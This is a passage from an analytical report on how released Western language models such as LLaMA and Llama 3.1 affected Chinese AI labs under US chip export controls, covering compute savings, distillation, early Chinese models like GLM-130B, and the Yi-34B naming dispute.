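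A published recipe can also be wrong for a lab with few chips. Meta wrote that it chose a dense design because it is more stable to train. That was sensible for a company that could use 31 million chip-hours on one run, but a chip-limited lab that copied the design at full size would have needed about as many. DeepSeek chose a different design. The parts of Meta's paper that a chip-limited lab could use were mostly those that don't depend on size, such as how to clean text and how to organize post-training.

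A released model can also generate training data for other models, which is called distillation. Llama 3.1's licence permitted this, unlike Llama 3's. Epoch estimates that about four billion tokens are enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025. Generating that many tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would take about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations, at two operations per weight for each token. That is a thousandth of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. Chips generate text much less efficiently than they train, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, generating the tokens would take only 1% of the chip time that training V3 did.

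Filtering works in a similar way. Grading 15 trillion tokens of web text with the 405B model would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times DeepSeek-V3's entire training run. A lab would instead use it to grade a sample of perhaps a million pages, then train a tiny model to imitate the grades. A tiny model with 100 million weights could grade all the text using another thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's compute.

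Epoch's rough guess is that training on a stronger model's outputs can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Its training also involved other improvements, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving. Smaller models trained this way keep less of the stronger model's ability. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on its answers scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 33.8%.

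Using a release to generate training data stays useful longer than running the weights, because a lab can use Llama to make data for a model with a completely different design. It is also the easiest use to replace, because a closed model can write much the same text, though the lab would have to pay for it and the model's owner could close the lab's account.

Savings in engineering are harder to convert into chips. When many developers use models with the same file formats and layout, one group's tools work for everyone. LLaMA-Factory, a Chinese-made program for adapting models, supports more than a hundred of them, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. A start-up that uses it saves on salaries because it doesn't have to write its own, but Chinese labs were not especially short of engineers. Some shared software does save chips directly. vLLM, which runs open models for many users at once,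 handles two to four times as many requests as earlier systems on the same hardware, so a lab that adopts it might need half as many chips to serve its customers. Berkeley academics, not Meta, started vLLM, so it might have existed without Llama, but with fewer good models to run and probably fewer people improving it.

### Why a lab might train its own model anyway

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with limited chips, trained a model from scratch and had good reasons to, even if training a model it could have downloaded took as much compute as a small lab would have in 21 months.

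A lab can't transfer the compute used to train Llama to another model, because each weight works only in combination with the others. Changing the number of layers or the vocabulary makes many of the weights useless. The lab can keep training Llama itself, or it can use Llama to teach a new model, though some of what Llama learned is lost. If the lab wants a mixture-of-experts design, it has to train almost from scratch.

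The most important reason chip scarcity doesn't always favour using a free model is the compute needed to run it. Writing one token takes about 810 billion operations with Llama 3.1 405B and about 74 billion with DeepSeek-V3. For a service that handles a trillion tokens a day, the leaner model saves about 7.4 × 10²³ operations daily, which makes up for the 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train it in less than five days. Even if the experiments used three times as much compute as the final run, the lab would recover the total in under three weeks. A service with only ten billion tokens a day would need 15 months to recover the final run alone. These numbers are rough because real chips lose time fetching data from memory, but they show that a lab with many users can save compute by training a leaner model, while a lab with few users is better off with the free one.

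This objection applies mainly to the 405B version. A start-up could run the 70-billion-weight Llama with about a sixth of the arithmetic that version needs, or the 8B version with a fiftieth. DeepSeek's design doesn't save memory either, since a lab has to keep all 671 billion weights in memory even though the model uses few of them at any moment.

Licences and language also limited how useful Llama was to Chinese labs. A company that built a product on the leaked LLaMA weights took a legal risk, though it could copy the published recipe without one. Later licences required products to display Llama's name and large companies to get Meta's permission. Meta had also trained LLaMA mostly on English, and the other languages it chose mainly use Latin or Cyrillic letters. A Chinese lab could teach the model Chinese with more training, but if that took a lot of compute, the lab might prefer to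 use it on a model of its own.

A lab also learns by training models. Engineers who have only adapted someone else's model don't know which data made it good or what to do when a long training run fails, and they have to wait for the next release for a better base. This is roughly Liang Wenfeng's distinction between launching an app and doing original research. A company that planned to compete at the frontier had to learn pretraining eventually, and could reasonably have decided that early practice was worth more than a few months of compute.

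Finally, released weights are useful to a lab for building products only while they are better than what it can train itself. Llama 3.1 405B was better than DeepSeek's own models for at most five months. The period may have been shorter for Alibaba, which released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. That model had only 72 billion weights but scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on several benchmarks, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. A weaker lab could have used Meta's model for a year or more.

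For the strongest labs, these objections weaken the argument considerably. DeepSeek would probably have gained little from having the 405B weights in 2024. It more likely gained knowledge, and perhaps some training data, from Western releases, mostly in 2023, when its team was new. The argument is much stronger for small start-ups, universities and companies that wanted to adapt a model for one industry. They had too few chips to train a good model and too few users to worry about the cost of running one, so downloading a released model could be their only way to have a competitive one in 2023. But most of them did not later come within months of the frontier, unless they used the head start to raise money and hire a pretraining team.

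The argument also holds only if the chip limits left Chinese labs short of compute. A lab that had stockpiled enough chips, or could rent them abroad, would have gained no more from a release than an American lab of the same size. The amount of compute the leading Chinese labs had therefore matters at least as much as what Meta published.

### Did the controls push Chinese developers towards open models?

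If scarce chips make open models more valuable, Chinese developers should have turned to them more as the controls tightened. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in government documents, model releases, research papers, patents and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, they conclude that American restrictions coincided with a shift in China towards open models and compute-saving research.

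The study's main test counts forks, which are copies programmers make of someone else's project in order to change it. It covers the five weeks before and after four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, the tighter controls of October 2023 and the export rules of December 2024. Around these events, projects related to language models gained 0.143 forks a week from developers the study links to China and 0.012 from those it links to the United States. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted chips. Comparing these projects with ones unrelated to language models helps rule out a general rise in Chinese developers' activity on GitHub.

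The rise amounts to about one extra fork per project every seven weeks. It is also uncertain who made the extra forks. The study assigns a fork to China if it happened at or before hour 17 and to the United States if it happened later. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study did not convert the times, the "Chinese" group includes all forks made during the European and Indian working day and the American morning.

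Timing is also a problem, because DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, just over three weeks after the December rules and inside the study's window. Chinese programmers may have been copying projects because of excitement about V3 rather than the new rules. Comparing language-model projects with other projects doesn't remove this effect, because V3 would have raised interest in language models specifically. The October 2022 controls are a cleaner case, since ChatGPT appeared more than seven weeks later, outside the window. But LLaMA had not been released by then, so forks from that autumn can't show that the controls made it more attractive.

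The evidence on research is similar. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms such as "quantization", "low-rank adaptation" and "training cost", and found that China's output on saving compute had risen relative to America's since the third quarter of 2022. But they measured the difference between the two countries' counts, which can grow even if neither country's priorities change. Suppose a tenth of each country's AI papers are always about efficiency. If Chinese papers rose from 1,000 to 2,000 a quarter and American papers from 800 to 1,200, China's lead in efficiency papers would grow from 20 to 80. Comparing the share of each country's papers that are about efficiency would be more convincing.

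Even a real change in priorities would have two possible explanations. Researchers short of chips would study how to use fewer of them. But several of the search terms describe ways of adapting or shrinking an existing model, and LLaMA gave researchers everywhere a good one to work with after February 2023. Some of the increase could therefore be an effect of its release, and the study cannot separate that from the effect of the controls. Chinese government plans were already promoting open and collaborative innovation by 2015, before both the controls and LLaMA.

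The study also found that developers in both groups forked Llama 3 at similar rates just after its release, but forking continued longer in the group associated with China. This fits the idea that Chinese developers had more use for a free American model. However, that interpretation relies on the same guess about location, and a fork copies code, which Meta distributed separately from the weights.

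The same paper also compared 189 official open models from the two countries with 1,792 versions that others had adapted from them. The best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, and their advantage was largest for models with fewer than ten billion weights. With so many more attempts, some adapted versions would have beaten the originals by luck or by training towards the test. But the pattern suggests that outsiders with little compute could improve a small released model and had much less to add to a large one.

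## What Chinese labs could build before Llama

Released weights save a lab time only if the model is better than what the lab can already build, so LLaMA's value to Chinese labs depended on what they could build when Meta released it in February 2023.

When Llama was released, Chinese developers had been training large language models for more than two years. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, some of which made images as well as text. The earliest, CPM, came out in December 2020 and had 2.6 billion parameters. By the end of 2021, three Chinese teams had each trained a model with more than GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

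### The largest models of 2021 and 2022

Huawei announced PanGu-α in April 2021 with several partners, including Peng Cheng Lab, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen. The model had 207 billion weights. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren et al., 2021) reports that it was trained on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend 910 processors, using Huawei's software. The team started with about 80 terabytes of raw Chinese text and kept 1.1 terabytes after removing spam, duplicates and web pages with more than three of 724 "sensitive" words.

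They tested smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion weights, on a range of Chinese tasks, and the 13-billion version did better on most. For the full-size model, they reported only samples of its writing and how well it predicted text. They judged about 90% of its poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable, but noted that its longer answers to questions could be irrelevant or illogical. When they asked it how clever cats can be, for example, it wrote a short essay that mentioned cats with cosmetic facial surgery and ended by repeating the question.

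Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, published Yuan 1.0, a language model with 246 billion weights, in October 2021. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) report in *Yuan 1.0* that they trained it on 2,128 GPUs with five terabytes of Chinese text, mostly drawn from more than 860 terabytes of web pages. By Inspur's count, the run took about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³. Baidu followed in December with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had 260 billion weights and was trained on Nvidia V100 chips and Huawei processors from Peng Cheng Lab. According to Ding and Xiao, it beat the previous best models on 68 language datasets. Baidu estimated that training it took about as much compute as training GPT-3.

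The most famous project was Wu Dao, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit that the city of Beijing and the science ministry have backed since 2018. In the summer of 2021, BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3, and *Forbes* called it "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China". Ding and Xiao think the coverage exaggerated its importance. Wu Dao 2.0 was a collection of separate models for text, images, or both, and BAAI published no paper that clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion weights.

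GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and its partner company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), is the best documented of these models. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022, *GLM-130B*) had 60 days on 768 Nvidia A100 chips across 96 servers. Between 6 May and 3 July 2022 they trained the model on 400 billion tokens, about half Chinese and half English, and in August they released the weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 44.8%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. It also beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which has twice as many weights, on all 12 Chinese tests the team tried.

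Tsinghua trained GLM-130B with about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, roughly as much compute as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and got roughly the same result two years later. Ding and Xiao's survey gives 4.6 × 10²² operations because it lists 96 chips instead of 96 servers with eight chips each.

### Why the number of weights was misleading

A model with more weights can store more, but only if it is trained on enough text. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that for a fixed amount of compute, a developer gets the best model with about 20 tokens of training text per weight. Until then, most developers, including OpenAI, had built models too large for the amount of text they used.

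| Model | Published | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 207 | 40 (possibly 400) | 0.2 (possibly 2) |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 246 | 180 | 0.7 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 | 400 | 3.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 13 | 1,000 | 77 |

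It is uncertain how many tokens Huawei used to train PanGu-α. Ding and Xiao write that training stopped after 40 billion, but the training settings in Huawei's paper imply about 400 billion. In that paper, Zeng, Ren and colleagues described their models as "still under-trained" because the error was still falling when they stopped. GLM-130B's MMLU score was also still rising when the team's 60 days of access to a computing cluster ended.

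LLaMA shows how much better a developer could do with similar resources. LLaMA-13B took about a quarter of GLM-130B's training compute, and Meta reported an MMLU score of 46.9%. LLaMA-65B took less than twice GLM-130B's compute and scored 63.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GLM-130B, since MMLU is in English and half of the model's training text was Chinese. But the gap is large, and compute explains only part of it. Tsinghua had trained too large a model on too little text, as other labs had until the Chinchilla paper appeared, a little over a month before GLM-130B's final run began.

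Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, made weight counts even less informative. Alibaba's M6-10T had ten trillion weights, 57 times as many as GPT-3, but by Ding and Xiao's figures its training used only about 1/57 of GPT-3's compute.

These models were also weak because their developers did little post-training. Huawei and Inspur tested their models by wording each task as a text for the model to complete. OpenAI had meanwhile trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, which made it far more useful without making it larger. The Tsinghua team mixed 74 instruction-style datasets into pretraining, but these made up only 5% of the tokens.

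Zeng, Liu and colleagues also tested how well the models learn from examples in the prompt, using 24 difficult tasks. With no examples, GLM-130B scored 13.3, ahead of GPT-3 (4.4) and Google's much larger PaLM (8.1). With one example, GLM-130B improved only to 14.9, while GPT-3 rose to 11.3 and PaLM to 37.8. The team suspected that its instruction data was too narrow and that Google's private training text was better and more varied.

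ERNIE 3.0, a ten-billion-parameter Baidu model, probably achieved the best result of any Chinese model on an English test in these years when it set a record on the SuperGLUE benchmark in July 2021. But developers usually trained their models further on each SuperGLUE task before testing them, so a high score doesn't mean the model could handle new tasks without such training. Wu and colleagues found that designs that did better after task-specific training were likely to do worse without it.

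### How far behind China was in 2023

In April 2023, Ding and Xiao judged that the performance of top Chinese models was "not far behind" the best in the West. They had read the papers, interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs and followed Chinese online discussion. They relied partly on model size as a rough proxy for quality, and partly on benchmark results like ERNIE 3.0's. They did not estimate the lag in months or years, and they acknowledged that models trained in different languages were hard to compare.

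Two months later, the same two authors published a much more pessimistic article in *Foreign Affairs* with Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University think tank and sat on OpenAI's board. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) reported that Chinese AI researchers they had spoken to thought Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind American ones. They described Chinese progress as largely reproducing and adjusting research from abroad, and expected it to slow if progress elsewhere slowed.

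Both assessments can be roughly right because they used different comparisons. In April the comparison was mostly with what Western labs had published by 2022, and in June it was with ChatGPT and GPT-4. The article was also meant to convince Americans that they could regulate AI without losing to China, which gave its authors a reason to emphasize Chinese weaknesses. The estimate of "at least two or three years" was an impression from conversations.

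In August 2022, GLM-130B matched GPT-3 on MMLU, 27 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. By this rough measure, Chinese labs were a little over two years behind. LLaMA-65B was itself about 14 months behind the frontier when it came out, since it beat DeepMind's Gopher, which had scored 60% in December 2021. A Chinese lab that would otherwise have stayed 27 months behind could therefore have gained about 13 months by downloading LLaMA. This is a rough upper estimate for one benchmark, because a lab that followed the Chinchilla paper would have closed some of the gap on its own.

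Industry insiders may also overestimate the lag. Fortune (2024) reported that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put Chinese generative AI at least two years behind in 2024, when the lag on Epoch's index was at most 14 months. Predictions were less accurate than assessments of the present. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recounts that Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, thought Chinese models were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT" because of censorship. He was clearly wrong by January 2025, but Chinese labs had had Llama for nearly two years by then, so his mistake doesn't show how they would have done without it.

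The two publications agree on hardware. Only three of the 26 teams said they had trained without Nvidia chips, and Toner, Xiao and Ding counted 17 models that used Nvidia chips. Chinese labs were short of compute even before the US restricted chip sales in October 2022. Alibaba planned to train PLUG, a model with 27 billion weights, on 128 A100s for 120 days, but stopped after 35. A free model would have helped a lab that was short of compute in 2021 even without export controls, which later made the shortage worse.

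### How much of this was Chinese work

The Chinese teams of 2021 and 2022 built their models without LLaMA, but they relied heavily on other Western work. The Tsinghua team took the layer width for GLM-130B from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and that width largely determined the model's size. It used English text from the Pile, a free dataset from the volunteer group EleutherAI. It split the model across chips with a method from Nvidia's Megatron paper and used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software. Inspur filtered its web pages with a classifier based on BERT, a language model whose weights Google had published in 2018. Huawei had its own chips and software, but it scored documents for quality with a method from the GPT-3 paper and took about two-thirds of its text from Common Crawl, an American archive of web pages.

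All of this was public before February 2023, so Chinese labs would still have had it if Western developers had stopped releasing models that month. The record of these years is therefore some evidence of how Chinese labs would have done in that case. It is much weaker evidence of how they would have done if Western researchers had never published anything. The delay would then surely have been far longer.

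The clearest test of independence is how much the Tsinghua team relied on OPT, the GPT-3-sized model that Meta offered to researchers who applied. The team reported that Meta had left its applications unapproved for months, so it took OPT's scores from Meta's paper. It also had to solve a problem that had troubled Meta's engineers, in which the training error suddenly jumped and the run collapsed. More than 30 preliminary attempts at full scale failed.

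Meta's engineers had handled these jumps by hand, skipping some data and changing the training settings during the run. The Tsinghua team found that a collapse usually came a few steps after a sudden spike in the size of the updates, and that the spikes usually started in the layer that turns words into numbers. Cutting the updates to that layer to a tenth of their size removed most of the spikes. The technique came from CogView, an earlier Chinese image model. The final run collapsed only three times, all late in training.

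Meta's OPT logbook could have helped the Tsinghua team only a little. Meta published it in May 2022, the month the team began its final run, so most of the failed attempts must have come earlier. The team did learn from Meta's account of the problem, since it compared its solution with Meta's, but its solution was different. It then published its own training notes and logs.

Some ideas also passed from Chinese labs to Western ones. LLaMA represents word order with rotary position encoding, a method that researchers at a Shenzhen company published in 2021. GLM-130B used it before LLaMA did.

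### ChatGPT as the trigger

Some people think the most important American contribution was ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI never published. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, quotes an unnamed source who believes DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared. According to the source, the company was looking for something important to do and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT persuaded Liang Wenfeng to bet on language models. The account comes from one anonymous source, but it fits the timing, since DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were both founded in 2023.

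ChatGPT can't explain the earlier Chinese models, because Huawei, Inspur, Baidu and BAAI had all trained theirs before it existed. They were responding to GPT-3. The PanGu-α team said it started its project because OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a restricted service and had trained it mainly on English. One BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". Both waves of Chinese effort therefore followed an American model that Chinese developers couldn't download.

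State-backed institutes, universities and large companies dominated the first wave, often with government compute. In the second, ChatGPT brought in start-ups and investors who wanted a product quickly. ChatGPT would have existed whether or not Meta published anything, so Chinese companies would have had that motive anyway. This supports the view that the releases made little difference. But being in a hurry also made a model they could download immediately more useful to them.

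Baidu's Ernie Bot is the closest thing to a test of what a Chinese company could build in response to ChatGPT without LLaMA. Baidu launched it in March 2023, about three weeks after LLaMA, so LLaMA can hardly have contributed much. Baidu had years of experience and one of the largest Chinese models, but it showed only prerecorded examples at the launch. Toner, Xiao and Ding report that users who later got access found it mediocre and that it made mistakes in basic arithmetic and translation. Also in March, the science minister, Wang Zhigang, acknowledged that "China must wait" for results comparable to ChatGPT's, according to The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower*.

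Ernie Bot suggests that in early 2023 a leading Chinese company could train a very large model but not yet turn it into a good assistant. It was a rushed first attempt, so it doesn't show how good Baidu would have become after another year without LLaMA. Baidu could not have learned how to make a good assistant from LLaMA's weights, because Meta had only pretrained the model. The weights would have been more useful to a company that lacked a good pretrained model to practise on.

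The lag seems to have roughly halved, from 27 months for GLM-130B on MMLU in August 2022 to 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The two lags were measured differently, so the comparison is approximate. LLaMA, the Chinchilla paper and the money that followed ChatGPT all reached Chinese developers during or shortly before this period, and two lags aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

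GLM-130B shows that Chinese labs could train at scale before LLaMA. A university team with 768 chips and no access to Meta's weights trained a model as good as GPT-3 and solved the engineering problems itself. This supports the view that Chinese labs would have managed without Llama. But GPT-3 was two years old by then, and no Chinese team had yet shown that it could train a model efficiently or make it a competent assistant, which supports the view that the releases mattered.

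The labs that later came closest to the frontier also differed in experience. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie had led the GLM-130B team. Alibaba had trained PLUG and several mixture-of-experts models. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, had co-founded Recurrent AI, one of Huawei's partners on PanGu-α. Several of BAAI's Wu Dao researchers also went on to lead AI start-ups, according to *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country’s adoption* (Jiang, 2024). DeepSeek, by contrast, had published no language model before LLaMA, so its first models are the most likely to show what a new lab gained from Meta's work.

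## What Chinese labs took from released Western models

DeepSeek and most other new Chinese labs built their first language models after Meta released LLaMA, and nearly all of those models resembled it. Journalists and officials often described them as "built on Llama". Meinhardt and colleagues write that many Chinese labs at first built on Llama "and its architecture", which already joins two practices with very different costs. It helps to separate four kinds of borrowing:

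- A lab can continue the weights. It downloads the trained model and trains it further, so Meta has already paid for most of the pretraining.
- A lab can copy the architecture. It arranges its model's layers as Meta did, but it starts from random numbers and does all the pretraining itself. It saves only the experiments that would have gone into the design.
- A lab can follow the recipe. It copies choices such as how much text to use for a model of a given size, how to clean the text and how fast to adjust the weights.
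- A lab can share tools and formats. It labels the parts of its model as Meta did, so that software written for Llama runs its model too.

Most labs did several of these at once. The table gives the closest tie to Llama for each of the main models.

| Model | Published | Who did the pretraining | Pretraining text | Closest tie to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese LLaMA | April 2023 | Meta, then a small Chinese team | Meta's, plus 20 to 120 gigabytes of Chinese | Weights continued |
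| Baichuan 2 | September 2023 | Baichuan | 2.6 trillion tokens | Recipe followed, architecture partly copied |
| Qwen | September 2023 | Alibaba | Up to 3 trillion tokens | Architecture copied |
| Yi | November 2023 | 01.AI | 3.1 trillion tokens | Architecture copied |
| DeepSeek LLM | November 2023 | DeepSeek | 2 trillion tokens | Architecture copied |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | DeepSeek | 8.1 trillion tokens | Tools and formats |
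| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek | 14.8 trillion tokens | Tools and formats |

### Continuing from Meta's weights

*Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) describes a well-known Chinese project that continued training Meta's LLaMA weights. The paper appeared in April 2023, two months after LLaMA. The team's first problem was LLaMA's vocabulary, which covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters and split each of the rest into three or four tokens. A 28-character sentence took 35 tokens. The team trained a separate vocabulary of 20,000 Chinese tokens and merged it with LLaMA's, which cut the same sentence to 16. The model could then fit about twice as much Chinese text in its context and generate it about twice as fast.

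The team continued pretraining on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, or 120 gigabytes for a "Plus" version. It couldn't afford to adjust all the weights, so it used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large table of weights and learns a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin tables. A 4,096-by-4,096 table holds 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 correction to it needs only about 65,000. Including the enlarged vocabulary, the team trained between 2% and 6% of each model's weights, on at most 48 Nvidia A40 chips.

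The project used Meta's LLaMA weights. For the chat version, the team followed the recipe of Alpaca, a Stanford adaptation of LLaMA, and trained the model on between 2 million and 4.3 million example instructions and answers. Some of these came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model.

The result was useful but limited. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Beijing start-up Baichuan, compared the chat version of the 13-billion-weight Plus model with Meta's original. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the adapted model scored 38.8 and the original 28.5. The adapted model scored slightly lower on the English MMLU exam (43.9 against 46.3) and much lower on school mathematics problems (12.0 against 20.6). Baichuan's own first 13-billion-weight model, which the company pretrained itself, scored 52.4 on C-Eval. Baichuan was advertising its models and had no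 reason to flatter a rival, but a trade-off of this kind is plausible when a team trains a few percent of the weights on a modest amount of new text.

Without LLaMA, a team this small could have started from BLOOM. BLOOM's vocabulary was much larger, and in Baichuan's comparison it encoded text about twice as compactly as Llama 2's. But BLOOM was a much weaker model for its size, so the team's model would have given worse answers despite its good Chinese vocabulary.

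### Training a new model on Llama's plan

Baichuan, Alibaba and 01.AI, a start-up founded in 2023 by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, all did their own pretraining. Baichuan's case shows how little time a lab with many chips would have saved by starting from Meta's weights. By the usual estimate, training the 13-billion version of Baichuan 2 took about 2 × 10²³ operations (6 × 13 billion weights × 2.6 trillion tokens). Yang and colleagues report using 1,024 Nvidia A800 chips at more than 180 trillion operations a second, which seems to be the speed of each chip. At that speed, the run would take about 13 days. On 48 equally fast chips it would take about nine months, and the A40s that Cui's team used are slower. For models of this size, Meta's weights could save Cui's team most of a year, but Baichuan at most two weeks of its final run, some of which it would have had to spend training LLaMA on Chinese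 text.

The new models still looked a lot like LLaMA. The smallest Yi and the 7-billion versions of Qwen and Baichuan 2 all have 32 layers, 32 attention heads and a width of 4,096 numbers per token, the same as LLaMA-7B. Qwen-14B and Baichuan 2-13B match LLaMA-13B in the same way. These matches don't prove that the labs copied Meta, because OpenAI had used the same dimensions for smaller versions of GPT-3 and listed them in its 2020 paper. Baichuan and Alibaba also used the same optimizer constants (0.9 and 0.95) as Meta, but OpenAI had published those for GPT-3 too. Baichuan raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, as Meta had done for LLaMA. This points more towards Meta, although 2,000 is a round number that anyone might choose.

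*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) says that Alibaba adopted the approach of LLaMA, which it describes as widely regarded as the top open-source language model. The report lists modifications, but nearly all of them (the way the model encodes word order, the type of normalization, the activation function) are also in LLaMA. The real differences are small, such as extra constants in the attention layers and higher numerical precision in one calculation. Alibaba built its vocabulary by adding Chinese characters and words to the one OpenAI had published with its tokenizer.

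The most important thing these labs could have learned from LLaMA was probably how much text to train on. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on 77 tokens per weight, far more than the Chinchilla paper recommended, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one of the same quality. GLM-130B had been trained on only three tokens per weight, but a year later the Chinese labs had gone further than Meta. Yi-34B was trained on about 90 tokens per weight, Baichuan 2-13B on 200 and Qwen-14B on about 214. 01.AI's technical report, *Yi* (2024), gives the same reason as Meta. About one trillion tokens would have been the best use of compute for a 34B model, but 01.AI used three trillion to get a stronger model that still fits on a single gaming graphics card once its weights are compressed.

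A lab could have worked this out from Chinchilla and its budget for serving customers. But LLaMA had shown that it worked, and a start-up deciding how to spend its only large training budget would value that evidence. It is hard to say how long the labs would have taken without LLaMA, but a few months seems more likely than a few years, since the idea needs no new technique.

The labs did much of the remaining work themselves. Before its main run, Baichuan trained a series of small models, from ten million to three billion weights, on up to a trillion tokens each. It fitted a curve to their errors to predict how well the full-size models would do, and says the predictions were accurate. It also added two techniques of its own to keep training stable. It tried two ways of encoding word order, found that the choice made little difference and used a different one for each size of model. It says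 it used LLaMA's method in the smaller model partly because fast attention software worked better with it. That software was also free, and some of the memory-saving code came from xFormers, a Meta project separate from LLaMA.

01.AI put the most effort into its data. It started with web pages from Common Crawl and a cleaning program called CCNet, which Facebook researchers had published in 2019. It then filtered the text with rules and with trained classifiers that scored quality, coherence and safety, and it grouped similar pages and discarded the bad groups. The engineers say they threw away a much larger share of the text than earlier pipelines did, and they credit the data for most of Yi's performance.

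Alibaba's results support the view that data mattered more than design. Qwen-14B has the same dimensions as LLaMA-13B, but it scored 66.3 on MMLU, while LLaMA-13B scored 47.7. Even LLaMA-65B, which is nearly five times as large, scored only 63.7. On C-Eval, Qwen-14B scored 72.1 and Llama 2 70B scored 50.1. Alibaba reported these scores itself, and Qwen-14B was trained on three times as much text as LLaMA-13B. Alibaba also mixed instruction data into the pretraining text, which tends to raise exam scores, though it says it removed examples that overlapped with the tests. Even so, Alibaba must have had considerable skill of its own to get so much more out of the same layout.

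### The dispute over Yi-34B

01.AI released Yi-34B on 6 November 2023, and it topped a ranking of open models. A few days later Hartford, a developer and researcher at Convai, pointed out on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that Yi had exactly the same structure as Llama, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors. Tensors are tables of numbers inside the model, which software finds by name. According to TechNode, Hartford asked 01.AI to re-release the model with Llama's names.

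Richard Lin of 01.AI replied that the team had renamed the tensors for experiments and forgotten to change them back. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, he apologizes for the confusion, and the company denies that it wanted to hide the model's source. 01.AI also told Chinese media that Yi's design was based on the proven structure of GPT. Hartford saw nothing strange in using another company's design. He said models with the same architecture could have "completely different" training data, and developers shared code and ideas all the time. A Hangzhou entrepreneur, who asked to remain anonymous, thought 01.AI should have credited Meta, as a researcher cites a paper.

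The story spread in February 2024, when the *New York Times* published an article on China's dependence on American technology, which the *Japan Times* reprinted. The article said that Lee had presented his system as an alternative to Meta's, but that some of its technology came from LLaMA. It also said that 01.AI "built on Meta's technology" and used fresh data to strengthen its own system. Most readers would take this to mean that 01.AI had downloaded Meta's model and trained it further.

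EleutherAI, the volunteer group that published the Pile dataset, argued in a detailed reply that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion, which was about compatibility. If one lab calls a layer "layer_one" and another calls it "layer_1", a program written for the first lab's model can't find the layer in the second. Hartford wanted Yi to work with the many programs written for Llama. EleutherAI said its own early models had caused the same problem. In its view, 01.AI had copied a standard design and then trained its own model, as every other lab did.

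The dimensions in 01.AI's report support EleutherAI's account. Yi-34B is 7,168 numbers wide, which matches no Llama model. The closest in size, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, is 6,656 wide. Yi's vocabulary has 64,000 entries, compared with Llama's 32,000. In both Yi models, several attention heads share keys and values, while in Meta's small models each head has its own. Llama's weights would not fit in Yi, so 01.AI can't simply have continued training Meta's model.

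01.AI's behaviour made the suspicion reasonable, though. It had marketed Yi as an alternative to Llama, and "experimental requirements" doesn't explain why it would need to rename two tensors. The company acknowledged that its code was based on LLaMA's implementation in one sentence of its technical report, published two weeks after the *Times* article. If it had said so in November, there would have been little to report. The complaint about missing credit was fair, but it doesn't show how much 01.AI gained from Meta.

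### Where Llama's components came from

EleutherAI also argued that 01.AI learned no secrets from Llama 2, because researchers had already published every component that distinguishes Llama 2 from the original Transformer, the design Google researchers introduced in 2017.

Most of these components concern attention, the part of the model that lets each word draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares each new token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, then combines their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. It does this many times in parallel, in separate "heads" that can learn to pick up different patterns.

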